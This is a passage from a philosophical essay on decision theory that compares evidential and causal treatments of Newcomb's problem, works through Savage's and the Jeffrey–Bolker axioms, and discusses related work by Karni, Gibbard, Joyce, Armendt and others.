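Evidential and causal decision theorists can therefore both accept Savage's formula but disagree about which states to put into it. According to Schwarz, each side accuses the other of making the student's mistake.

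### Newcomb's problem in two tables

The usual table for Newcomb's problem takes the predictor's forecast as the state.

| | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by 1,000 in each column. But we could equally well ask whether the predictor is right.

| | Predictor right (0.9) | Predictor wrong (0.1) |
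|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates. Savage's formula, with one credence per column, gives 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 for one-boxing and 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000 for two-boxing. These are the same as the news values.

Each partition is independent of the act in only one sense. The predictor has already made the forecast, so it is causally independent of the choice, but the choice is strong evidence of what the forecast was. Whether the predictor is right is evidentially independent of the choice, since we assumed 90% accuracy whichever act the agent takes, but it depends causally on the choice. If the forecast was "one box", the agent makes it right by taking one box and wrong by taking two.

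Both tables satisfy separability, since an act's score in each is a sum over the columns. P3 rules out one-boxing only if the agent's options are the functions in the first table. If they are the functions in the second, P3 rules out neither act, because each is better in one column. So whether a one-boxer violates Savage's axioms depends on which table is used, and the axioms don't specify that.

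The reversal can occur without a predictor. Schwarz considers a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each confess or stay silent without knowing what the other will do. A suspect who confesses gets 5 years if her partner also confesses and none if her partner stays silent. If she stays silent, she gets 8 years if her partner confesses and 1 year if her partner is also silent. Confessing is therefore better whatever her partner does. But suppose she is 80% confident that her partner will do the same as she does, because they think alike. With the states "partner does the same" and "partner does the opposite", the expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years for confessing and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years for staying silent.

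### States as functions from acts to results

We can put both Newcomb tables into a larger one with the method that solved the student's problem, which was to define each state by what would happen on each option. Newcomb's problem has two acts and two possible contents of the closed box, so there are four such states. The box might be full whatever the chooser does, empty whatever the chooser does, full if the chooser takes one box and empty if the chooser takes two, or the reverse.

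| | Always full | Always empty | Matches | Opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

The left half of this table is the table of forecasts, and the right half is the table in which the predictor is right or wrong. Someone who uses one of the smaller tables in effect gives zero credence to the other half.

Let f, e, m and o be her credences in the four states, in the order of the table. Subtracting the second row from the first gives

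EU(one box) − EU(two boxes) = −1,000f − 1,000e + 999,000m − 1,001,000o.

Because the four credences add up to 1, this equals 1,000,000(m − o) − 1,000. One-boxing wins exactly when m − o exceeds 0.001.

A causal theorist who is certain that her choice can't affect the contents has m = o = 0, so she prefers two-boxing by 1,000. The one-boxer's credence that the box is full is 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, so f + m = 0.9 and f + o = 0.1. Subtracting gives m − o = 0.8, so she prefers one-boxing by 799,000. The decision is the same whether m = 0.9 and o = 0.1, as in the table with the predictor right or wrong, or m = 0.8 and f = e = 0.1.

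The smoking lesion problem works the same way. Let m be the agent's credence that she gets cancer only if she smokes, and o her credence that she gets it only if she refrains. With the earlier utilities, smoking is better by 1 − 10(m − o), so she should smoke if m − o is below 0.1. For the evidential theorist, m − o is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she refrains. For the other two theorists it is 0, so they smoke. A functional theorist therefore gives "matches" a high credence in Newcomb's problem and zero credence in the lesion case.

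This turns the dispute into one about credences in functions, but the parties read the "if" in those functions differently. A one-boxer need not believe that taking two boxes would make a million dollars disappear. If "matches" means that it would, her credence in "matches" may be as low as any causal theorist's. The forum post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes evidential, causal and functional readings of "what would happen if I chose this action?", and a rational agent might well have a different credence in "matches" on each.

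Economists have a general theory of such states. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, starts from a set of actions and a set of consequences, and defines a state as any function from the actions to the consequences. *A Note on States and Acts* has an example of the same form as ours, with two actions (owning something and not owning it) and two possible consequences (100 and 0), so there are again four states.

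Karni applies the method to Savage's example. Someone making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders about a sixth. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage has two states, "good" and "rotten", but Karni's method gives four, because the egg might be good if broken into the bowl and rotten if broken into the saucer, or the other way round. A cook who trusts both inspections gives the two extra states no credence and is left with Savage's two. Karni stresses that the cook rules them out himself, while in Savage's version the theorist has ruled them out in advance. Similarly, anyone who writes down only the table of forecasts has already decided on the agent's behalf that the contents would be the same whatever she chose.

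Karni points out that the evidence about which function is true is always incomplete. A patient who has surgery at one hospital never learns how the same surgery would have gone at another. An agent who takes one box and finds a million has ruled out "always empty" and "opposes", but not "always full" or "matches". The predictor's record doesn't help either, because one-boxers find a million nine times out of ten whether the contents respond to the choice or a reliable forecast fixed them beforehand.

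### The causal theorist's rule

Causal theorists do have a rule for choosing states: use Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which spell out the effects of each available act on whatever matters to the agent. Gallow explains that if there is always a definite fact about which outcome each act would have, we can write a dependency hypothesis as a list of conditionals, one for each act: "if I were to take one box, I would get $1,000,000; if I were to take both, I would get $1,001,000". Such a list is a function from acts to outcomes, and Lewis's formula is then Savage's with these functions as states:

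EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × U(A, K),

where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. With the conditionals read this way, the contents neither match nor oppose the choice, and two-boxing wins.

Gibbard and Harper's formula can go wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Gallow imagines a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land, so that "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. An agent should then have zero credence in both conditionals. The formula therefore gives the bet a value of 0, the same as declining it, although anyone who takes it is certain to lose at least $99. Lewis avoids this by letting the hypotheses specify chances, such as "if I took the bet, there would be a 50% chance of heads".

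It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* discusses an example from Cian Dorr in which Frank has spent his life defending a true, deterministic theory of physics. Frank would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure that he won't. On Lewis's account of conditionals, if Frank were to act differently, the past would be the same but the laws of nature would be slightly different. Frank's theory would then be false and his life's work would be a mistake, so according to Gibbard and Harper's formula, he should keep the money.

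Counting only the causal consequences of an act would exclude differences in the laws, since a donation does not cause them, but it would also exclude things the agent may care about. If Frank cares about speaking the truth for its own sake, the restricted theory would ignore whether his statement is true, because its truth is not a causal consequence of his making it. Causal theorists can probably revise the theory to handle these cases, but each revision requires a further judgement about which facts to treat as independent of the act, and the preference axioms don't help with those judgements.

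Functional theorists have a different complaint, that the causal theorist's dependency hypotheses leave out the forecast's dependence on the agent's decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending functional theory, calls these hypotheses "systematically impoverished".

Even the causal theorist's states are not evidentially independent of the act. Fusco shows in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that credences in these conditionals turn into evidential probabilities once the agent learns which act she has performed. If she is sure that she will two-box, her credence that the box would be full if she took only that one is 0.1. If she then learned that she had taken only that box, her credence would rise to 0.9. A causal theorist doesn't deny this, but thinks the agent should use 0.1 when deciding.

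### Gibbard's two conditions

Allan Gibbard showed in 1984 how a causal theorist could use Savage's theorem. He kept Savage's axioms and added two conditions on what the agent believes about the states, as James Joyce explains in the chapter *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*.

- Definiteness of outcome: for every state S, every act A and everything X that the agent cares about, she is certain, given S, that X would be true if she did A, or else certain that it would be false.
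- Instrumental act independence: for every state S and every act A, she is certain that S would obtain if she did A if and only if S does obtain.

If both conditions hold, the expected utility from Savage's theorem equals causal expected utility. The table of forecasts meets both conditions, but the student's first table meets neither. Given only that she fails, the student can't be certain whether she would have passed if she had studied, so the outcome of studying isn't settled. Her failing may also depend on her not having studied. The table with the predictor right or wrong also meets neither condition if the agent hasn't decided yet. Given only that the predictor is right, the agent isn't certain what she would get if she took one box, since she would get $1,000,000 if the forecast was "one box" and nothing if it was "two boxes". Whether the predictor is right also depends on her choice,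 because if it is right about her taking two boxes, it would have been wrong had she taken one.

Neither of Gibbard's conditions follows from Savage's axioms. An undecided evidential theorist violates both conditions if she uses "right" and "wrong" as her states, together with the position of a spinning pointer so that P6 can hold. She still satisfies P1 to P6, because she ranks every function on those states by its expected utility.

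She could replace them with the evidential conditions that each state together with an act settles everything she cares about and that Cr(S | A) = Cr(S) for every state and act. Savage's theorem would then support evidential theory just as well. Neither independence condition can be stated in Savage's own terms, which include no conditionals about what an act would bring about and no credences in the agent's acts. Mongin (2019), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, makes a related complaint about the probabilities of ordinary events. Savage's postulates establish that the agent has a unique probability function but don't account for its independence properties.

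Joyce notes that with Gibbard's additions the theorem no longer rests on preferences alone. Joyce considers this quite appropriate and thinks it is a mistake to try to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire. That seems a reasonable defence of a causal theory. But because Gibbard's conditions aren't axioms about preference, an evidential theorist can reject them without rejecting any of those axioms. Brad Armendt proposed to pick out suitable states by a test on the agent's conditional preferences instead of Gibbard's conditions.

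### Acts that influence the states

Economists usually call this problem moral hazard, as when someone with generous fire insurance becomes careless with matches. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) discusses a manager who can bet on whether a colleague's employee gets a promotion. She can set the probability of promotion anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4 by giving her colleague good or bad advice. An observer sees her bets but not her advice.

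In the simplest case, giving advice costs her nothing. She then values a bet f at

V(f) = max E(f), taken over the probabilities she can bring about,

where E(f) is the bet's expected utility. A bet that pays $100 if the employee gets the promotion is worth $75 to her (with utility linear in money), and so is a bet that pays $100 if he doesn't. If these values reflected her credences, they would add up to 1.5.

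She also violates separability. Add a fair coin, which she can't influence, and compare four bets.

| | Promotion, heads | Promotion, tails | No promotion, heads | No promotion, tails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| G | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| F′ | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| G′ | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

F and G differ only in the two middle columns, where F′ matches F and G′ matches G. She prefers F to G, so by P2 she should prefer F′ to G′. But she prefers G′, and this isn't irrational, because the outer columns affect which advice she will give and therefore how likely the middle columns are. Baccelli concludes that Savage's framework of states and functions can still describe such an agent, even though his expected utility model can't. The formula is a mirror image of a model by Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which a cautious agent judges each bet by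 the least favourable of several probability functions.

Separability can't tell us in this way which states depend on the act in Newcomb's problem, because evidential and causal theorists each satisfy Savage's axioms in their own partition of the states but not in the other's. Suppose that before choosing her boxes the agent receives a side bet so large that the money in the boxes hardly matters, and that the predictor is still 90% accurate. An evidential theorist would value a bet on "one box predicted" at 0.9 of the prize, because she would then take one box. She would also value a bet on "two boxes predicted" at 0.9, because she would then take two. These values violate the axioms, but she would value bets on the predictor's being right and wrong at 0.9 and 0.1, which satisfies them. Now take a causal theorist who is 90% sure that the forecast was "two boxes" and doesn't change her mind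 as she deliberates. She values a bet on "two boxes predicted" at 0.9 and a bet on "one box predicted" at 0.1, which satisfies the axioms. But she violates them when she bets on whether the predictor is right. She would pay 0.9 of the prize for a bet on its being right, since she could take two boxes, and the same for a bet on its being wrong, since she could take one.

Jacques Drèze, who worked on moral hazard from 1961 onwards, used bets whose prizes are themselves lotteries with known odds in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences* (1987). Suppose a random device decides which of two such bets an agent holds. An axiom due to Anscombe and Aumann requires her not to care whether the device runs before or after she observes the state. The manager does care if a coin decides whether she is betting for or against the promotion. If she sees it land before she gives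 her advice, her expected winnings are $75, but if it lands only after the promotion decision, they are $50 whatever she advises. *Moral expectation with moral hazard* therefore weakens the axiom and requires only that the agent never strictly prefer the later draw. Together with the other usual axioms, the weaker axiom implies that she has a utility function and a set of possible probability functions, and ranks each act by the highest expected utility she can reach within the set.

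Karni uses no lotteries with known odds, but assumes that we can observe the agent's actions. As Baccelli describes it, the agent has preferences over pairs of an action and a bet, and the actions may be burdensome in themselves. The probabilities can vary with the action. In Newcomb's problem, we could ask how much the agent would pay for a small bet that the million is there, first when the bet is paired with "take one box" and then when it is paired with "take both". An evidential theorist's prices would correspond to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a causal theorist's to the same q in both cases. We could tell from such preferences which theory she follows, but the model allows either.

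Preferences that do satisfy Savage's axioms don't prove that the agent thinks the states are independent of her acts. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that any expected utility preferences also have infinitely many representations in which the probabilities vary with the act. Suppose an act has utilities 0, 5 and 10 in three states. Its expected utility is 5 if each state has a probability of 1/3, and also if the probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. We could assign the second set of probabilities to this act alone without changing its rank.

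### The Causal Savage Theorem

Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, prove what they call a Causal Savage Theorem. It is about an agent who doesn't know the causal structure of her environment. She considers several causal graphs, each with its own probabilities, and has a credence in each graph. To a version of Savage's axioms they add one more: choosing an act corresponds to intervening on a variable in the true causal model. The theorem then says that her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms if and only if she can be represented as maximising

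EU(A) = Σ U(c) × [Σ Cr(g) × P_g(c | do(A))],

where c ranges over outcomes and g over causal graphs.

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues begin their proof with the ordinary theorem, which gives an act's value as a sum of utilities multiplied by the probabilities of events. They then divide each event according to the values of the variables, the true graph, and the variable on which the agent intervened. The "do" appears in the last step, where their new axiom allows them to treat the agent's choice as an intervention. Everything causal in the conclusion comes from that axiom. If we assumed instead that choosing sets the output of the agent's decision procedure, the same kind of argument would lead to functional theory. They say that they want to avoid the debate between causal and evidential theory, and that the classical theorems "have no a priori causal interpretation".

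In Newcomb's problem, the million is equally likely whichever act the agent sets, in any graph where the forecast comes before the act and is independent of it once she intervenes. But if she has a small credence r in a graph where her choice influences the opaque box's contents, so that they match it with probability 0.9, then m − o is 0.8r. By the formula, one-boxing then has the higher expected utility if r is greater than 1/800. A causal theorist who isn't quite certain that backward causation is impossible may therefore have to take one box.

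### Acts that nobody could perform

Another drawback of using Savage's theorem here is that the agent must rank every function from states to outcomes. Newcomb's problem has two states and four possible amounts of money, so there are 4² = 16 functions, and she can perform only two of them. The other 14 include constant acts, such as getting $1,000,000 whether the box is full or empty.

For sums of money this is only mildly artificial, since a rich bookmaker could offer the student all 16. The problem is much worse when the outcomes include more of what she cares about. She would then have to rank an act that yields "passes without studying" in every state, even the one in which she fails whether or not she studies. That is a contradiction, because her new states already specify what would happen on each of her options.

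Adding the missing acts to the list of options doesn't help. In Karni's method, a state must specify the consequence of every available action, so each new action requires a finer set of states. Two actions and two consequences give 4 states, and there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from these states to the consequences. If all 16 became actions, there would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states and far more functions on them. Repeating the step always leaves more functions than actions, so the functions beyond the basic actions have to remain hypothetical bets.

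The credences that the theorem assigns also depend on which acts we treat as constant. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro in the first state and two in the second, and an agent ranks bets by the average number of dollars they pay in the two states. If we treat a fixed sum in dollars as a constant outcome, her credence in each state is 1/2. But a euro is worth a whole dollar to her in the first state and half a dollar in the second. If we treat a fixed sum in euros as constant, the same preferences give her a credence of 2/3 in the first state and 1/3 in the second. *State-Dependent Utilities* uses representations of this kind to explain a difficulty that Savage had noticed in "small worlds", the simplified tables that people use for particular decisions. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes the assumption that constant acts have constant utility as a convention, which no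 observation of an agent's choices could refute.

Joyce argues against basing causal theory on Savage's theorem because the theorem relies on constant acts and has trouble with small worlds. Evidential theorists have even more reason to look elsewhere. If the states are the possible forecasts, a bookmaker can offer bets on them that have nothing to do with which boxes the agent takes. But if the states are "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", it is hard to make sense of a third act, which is neither taking one box nor taking both, because the predictor made no forecast about it and so would be neither right nor wrong. Evidential theorists usually avoid this difficulty by adopting Jeffrey's theory, in which acts are propositions with credences of their own and the formula gives the same answer however the states are partitioned.

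## Evidential decision theory and the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms

Savage's agent has credences in states, utilities for outcomes and preferences between acts. In Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "I take both boxes", "the forecast was 'one box'" and "I get $1,000". We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The agent has credences in all propositions and ranks them in a single preference order. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, treats this as a ranking of news, in which the agent prefers X to Y if she would rather learn that X is true than that Y is true.

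In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's acts are the propositions she can make true. She needs credences in these propositions too, though some philosophers doubt that an agent can have credences about her own acts while deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the agent seems to assess her options from a third-person perspective.

### Jeffrey's formula

If the agent learned A and nothing else, her credence in each world w would be Cr(w | A). A natural measure of how good this news would be is the average utility of the worlds, weighted by those credences:

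U(A) = Σ Cr(w | A) × U(w).

(I.e. the sum runs over worlds, and we assume there are finitely many.) Now sort the worlds by any partition. For a world w in which S is true, Cr(w | A) equals Cr(S | A) × Cr(w | A and S). If we substitute this and add up the worlds in each S separately, we get Jeffrey's formula:

U(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × U(A and S).

This looks like the evidential formula we started with, but A and S no longer have to together determine the outcome. U(A and S) is itself a news value and can average over the outcomes that remain possible given A and S, so the formula works with any partition.

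Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem is undecided, with a credence of 0.5 in each act. The predictor is still 90% accurate.

| | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box | credence 0.45, $1,000,000 | credence 0.05, $0 |
| Two boxes | credence 0.05, $1,001,000 | credence 0.45, $1,000 |

Jeffrey's formula gives the same values as before, 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, whether the states are the two forecasts or "predictor right" and "predictor wrong".

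A better test uses a more artificial partition, whose two states are "the million is there and a fair coin lands heads" and its negation.

- One box: 0.45 × 1,000,000 + 0.55 × 818,182 = 900,000.
- Two boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 53,632 = 101,000.

The 818,182 is the average of what she would expect if she one-boxed and the negation were true: $1,000,000 with credence 0.45/0.55 and nothing with credence 0.10/0.55. The same calculation for two-boxing gives 53,632.

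### The axioms

Jeffrey acknowledges in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that the mathematician Ethan Bolker had already proved the theorem that made the theory possible. In the axioms below, ∨ means "or", A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B, and two propositions are incompatible if they can't both be true.

- Atomless algebra: the propositions form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. "Complete" means that the algebra contains every disjunction of its members, even infinite ones, along with their negations. "Atomless" means that for every A that isn't a contradiction, there is a strictly stronger B that isn't a contradiction either. The agent ranks everything in the algebra except the contradiction.
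- Ordering: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if a chain of ever weaker (or ever stronger) propositions X₁, X₂, … has a limit X, and A ≻ X ≻ B, then from some point on A ≻ Xₙ ≻ B.
- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible, then A ≻ B implies A ≻ A ∨ B ≻ B, and A ~ B implies A ~ A ∨ B ~ B.
- Impartiality: suppose A, B and C are pairwise incompatible, A ~ B, C is not ranked with them, and A ∨ C ~ B ∨ C. Then A ∨ D ~ B ∨ D for every D incompatible with A and B.

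Because the algebra is atomless, there are no final outcomes. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) illustrates this with one of Savage's own outcomes, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get a cramp and drown, so even the value of the swim depends on her credences. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) uses the same feature to model people who come to see their options in more detail. In its example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they split "divide the orange" into more specific acts and notice that one wants the seeds and the other the rind.

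Continuity prevents sudden jumps in the ranking. Averaging requires that if you learn only that A or B is true, you rank this news no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse. Broome points out that this is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because it weights A and B only by the agent's actual credences, while independence also covers mixtures with any other probabilities.

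The sure-thing principle is not one of the five axioms, and an agent who obeys them all can violate it if her acts are evidence about the states. If her acts are not evidence about the states, Cr(S | A) is the same for every act, and the common parts of two acts cancel as in Savage's theory.

Impartiality is the obscure one. Suppose A and B both have utility u and C has a different utility v. By Jeffrey's formula,

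U(A ∨ C) = [Cr(A) × u + Cr(C) × v] / [Cr(A) + Cr(C)].

The less likely A is, the closer the value of A ∨ C is to v. So A ∨ C and B ∨ C are equally good exactly when A and B are equally likely. This lets us use C to test whether A and B have equal credence, and Impartiality requires every test proposition to give the same result. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we have to explain the axiom with the formula it is supposed to support, but adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect.

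Bolker's theorem says that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there are a credence function and a utility function that represent them and obey Jeffrey's formula. The product Cr(A) × U(A), like Cr(A), adds up over incompatible propositions, so utility is a ratio of two additive quantities. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains that even without Impartiality, Averaging and some continuity conditions guarantee a function j(x, A) that is additive in A, increases with the number x, and equals zero when x is A's utility. Impartiality forces j into the form x × Cr(A) − Cr(A) × U(A).

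### Why preferences don't fix the credences

The credences in Savage's theory are unique once we assume that utilities don't vary with the state, but those in Jeffrey's theory usually aren't. Suppose the agent in the umbrella example is undecided. Here are two descriptions of her.

| | Credence | Utility | New credence | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it, rain | 0.3 | 5 | 0.285 | 5 |
| Take it, no rain | 0.2 | 5 | 0.19 | 5 |
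| Leave it, rain | 0.3 | 0 | 0.435 | 0 |
| Leave it, no rain | 0.2 | 10 | 0.09 | 21.1 |

In the new description, the credence in each proposition X is the old credence multiplied by 1.45 − 0.1 × U(X), and the utility of X is 0.95 × U(X) / (1.45 − 0.1 × U(X)). The new credences still add up to 1, and Jeffrey's formula still holds. The new utility rises whenever the old one does, so the ranking of propositions is the same. But her credence in rain goes up from 0.6 to 0.72, and she now thinks rain is more likely if she leaves the umbrella at home.

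With the new numbers, taking the umbrella still has the higher evidential expected utility, at 5 compared with 3.6 for leaving it. But the causal ranking reverses if she is sure that umbrellas don't affect the weather. Taking it was better under the old numbers, by 5 to 4, but leaving it now has a causal expected utility of 0.28 × 21.1 = 5.9, compared with 5 for taking it. So preferences about news determine which act an evidential theorist should choose, but not which act a causal theorist should choose.

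Savage avoids the problem by using more preferences. He can put the same prize on any two events and ask which bet the agent prefers, even if nobody could arrange such a bet. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep their own probabilities when we combine them, and the test for equal credence works only if the agent likes both propositions equally. Her preferences don't even determine which of two propositions she thinks is more likely. In the table, she first finds the two acts equally likely, and then finds leaving the umbrella more likely. *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2025) gives the general reason that, over an infinite algebra, two probability functions that order all propositions the same way are the same function.

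The credences are unique if utilities are unbounded both above and below, but Joyce thinks rational preferences should be bounded. Joyce therefore adds axioms for how the agent ranks propositions by confidence, and links this ranking to her preferences. This won't satisfy someone who wants to derive all of an agent's beliefs from her preferences. Joyce replies that a Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some events unlikely.

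### Does partition invariance favour evidential theory?

With Savage's formula, the choice of states could reverse the verdict on Newcomb's problem, and the axioms didn't determine which states to use. Jeffrey's formula doesn't require choosing states. The agent also doesn't have to rank impossible acts or have any opinions about causation. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* grants that Bolker's theorem seems to count strongly in favour of the evidential approach.

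Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds that if we accept Jeffrey's formula for the utility of propositions, an act's evidential expected utility is its utility. Evidential theorists can then say that a rational agent chooses whichever option she finds most desirable. This sounds better than having to say, as causal theorists do, that she should sometimes choose a less desirable one.

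I don't think partition invariance favours either side, though. It holds because we use one probability function throughout the evaluation of an act, whether or not we got that function by conditioning. Suppose our undecided agent evaluates each act with her credence in the forecast held at 0.5. One-boxing is then worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If we instead sort the possibilities by whether the predictor is right, two-boxing is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000, which is again 501,000. Joyce gives a general causal formula with this property and thinks any reasonable decision theory must have it.

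Evidential theory does have a simpler way to determine the probabilities. An agent's credences conditional on an act follow from her unconditional credences, as long as she gives the act positive credence, whereas a causal theorist also has to know which facts to hold fixed.

### Armendt's windfall

The axioms would support evidential theory more strongly if two-boxers violated them. Preferring two boxes to one does not by itself violate them, since an agent who thought the forecast was independent of her choice would have the same preference. To tell whether two-boxers violate the axioms, we need to look at more of their preferences. Armendt (1988) does this in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, a defence of causal theory, by adding a small windfall to Newcomb's problem.

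The windfall is $1,000 that arrives tomorrow. It has no causal or statistical connection with the choice, the forecast or the boxes. Suppose its probability is 0.01 and the agent remains undecided.

| Proposition | Credence | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X: both boxes, one box predicted, no windfall | 0.0495 | 1,001,000 |
| Y: one box, one box predicted, windfall | 0.0045 | 1,001,000 |
| Z: one box, one box predicted, no windfall | 0.4455 | 1,000,000 |
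| F: two boxes predicted | 0.5 | 910 |

She is indifferent between X and Y. Armendt then uses F and Z as test propositions and considers two further indifferences:

- X ∨ F ~ Y ∨ F
- X ∨ Z ~ Y ∨ Z

If the indifference with F holds and the one with Z fails, her preferences violate Impartiality.

The indifference with Z fails because she prefers X ∨ Z to Y ∨ Z. If X ∨ Z is true, one box was predicted and there is no windfall, but she might still get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. If Y ∨ Z is true, one box was predicted and she takes one box, but she might still get the windfall. Armendt stipulates that the windfall is much less likely than two-boxing, but the relevant comparison is with the probability of two-boxing given that one box was predicted. That probability is 0.1 here, well above the windfall's 0.01. She therefore values X ∨ Z at 1,000,100 and Y ∨ Z at 1,000,010.

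About the indifference with F, Armendt says only "I see no reason to doubt" that it holds. One reason to doubt it is that X is eleven times as likely as Y. By Jeffrey's formula, X ∨ F is worth 91,000 and Y ∨ F about 9,831, because learning X ∨ F leaves her a much better chance of a million than learning Y ∨ F does. If she ranks these disjunctions as news, both of Armendt's indifferences fail, and her preferences don't violate Impartiality.

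Armendt has preferences for action in mind, which a causal theorist measures by causal expected utility. One way to extend this measure to X ∨ F, which isn't an act, is to keep the credence in each forecast at 0.5, work out the proposition's value under each forecast using Jeffrey's formula, and average the results, ignoring any forecast the proposition rules out. Then X ∨ F is worth 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 910 = 500,955, and so is Y ∨ F. X and Y both require that one box was predicted, so the difference in their probabilities doesn't affect these values. The indifference with F now holds but the one with Z still fails, so these preferences violate Impartiality.

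This rescues the premise, but only by relying on the causal way of supposing. The rule also violates Averaging, even in a case with no windfall. "One box, and one box predicted" is worth 1,000,000, and "both boxes" is worth 501,000. Their disjunction is worth 0.5 × 1,000,100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500,550, which is less than either. That's a strange way to rank propositions, and a causal theorist could reasonably limit her preferences for action to acts. She would then have no such preference between Armendt's disjunctions, and wouldn't violate Impartiality.

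### Preference for news and preference for action

Causal theorists can therefore accept all of the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms as axioms about news. Armendt agrees that preferences for news satisfy them. A two-boxer would be delighted to learn that she was going to take one box, and she ranks "I take one box" above "I take both boxes", but she still takes both. To show that she is irrational, we need the further principle that one should choose the act that would be the best news, which is not one of the axioms.

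Broome similarly distinguishes valuation from decision, using an example from economics. A government is deciding whether to expand the money supply, and the public will probably have predicted its decision. If it expands, the likely result is inflation, and if it doesn't, nothing much changes. But expanding has the better result whatever the public expects. It increases employment if the public expects no expansion, and it leads to inflation rather than a depression if the public expects expansion. Broome thinks Jeffrey's theory is right that it would be better if the government didn't expand, even if it is wrong about what the government should do. Causal theory cannot express that judgement about value.

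Jeffrey originally held that it makes no effective difference whether you rank acts as acts or as news, "for you make the news" (quoted in Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*). I think this claim is central to the dispute. The agent does make it true that she takes one box, but Gallow objects that the news also includes what the world has already provided, and she doesn't make that part true. We can split the conditional credences in Jeffrey's formula into credences about things the act can't affect and credences about what it would bring about given those things. Causal theorists remove the act's influence on the first kind. An evidential theorist will ask why she should ignore evidence she has, and the axioms don't settle that question.

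Other evidential theorists apply the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem and take both boxes. Here the tickle is the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Once she takes it into account, what she would prefer to learn she will do matches what she prefers to do. Gallow replies that she may not know her own beliefs and desires, or how they will lead to a choice. She may also choose without reflecting at all, and we would still want to say whether she chose rationally.

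Bas van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma causes more trouble for the defence. Two similar prisoners each know that they might slip and do the opposite of what they chose. Their slips are correlated, but neither causes the other. However well a prisoner knows her own mind, what she actually does is still evidence about what her partner does. Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober reply that the more an agent's slips follow such a correlation, the less appropriate decision theory is. Armendt thinks it applies as long as deliberation makes some difference to what the agent does, which seems right to me.

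Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, notes that a causal theorist would see conditioning on a tickle as controlling for a confounder. The tickle defence may reach the causal theorist's answer by using the same causal knowledge, described in different terms.

### Acts the agent is sure about

Jeffrey's formula also has a problem when the agent is certain what she will do. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, conditioning on "I take both boxes" changes nothing, so its news value equals that of a tautology. For "I take one box", the ratio Cr(S and A) / Cr(A) is 0/0, so the news value is undefined. I earlier gave one-boxing a value of 900,000 even for an agent certain of two-boxing, but that value can't be calculated from the ratio.

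The axioms don't help when an option has zero credence, because Averaging excludes such propositions. If B had zero credence, A ∨ B would have the same utility as A, even when the agent preferred A to B. Broome reports Bolker's suggestion that we leave such propositions out of the algebra, which is awkward when one of them is an option.

Jeffrey responded by distinguishing the agent's desires before she decides from her desires afterwards. If the tautology has a higher value after she decides on two boxes than before, she can say that she is better off for having made that decision. But *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* objects that she still can't compare the acts she has rejected with one another. Someone who is sure of doing A may want to say that B would have been the next best, and C worse.

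The chapter's repair is to replace ordinary conditional credences with a Rényi–Popper measure. This takes conditional probability as basic, instead of defining it as a ratio. Write Cr(X // B) for the probability of X given B. For each B that can serve as a condition, these probabilities obey the usual laws and Cr(B // B) = 1. They also obey the multiplication rule

Cr(X and C // B) = Cr(X // C and B) × Cr(C // B).

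When B has positive credence, Cr(X // B) is the usual ratio. When B has zero credence, it can still be any number from 0 to 1. The news value of an act is then

U(A) = Σ Cr(S // A) × U(A and S),

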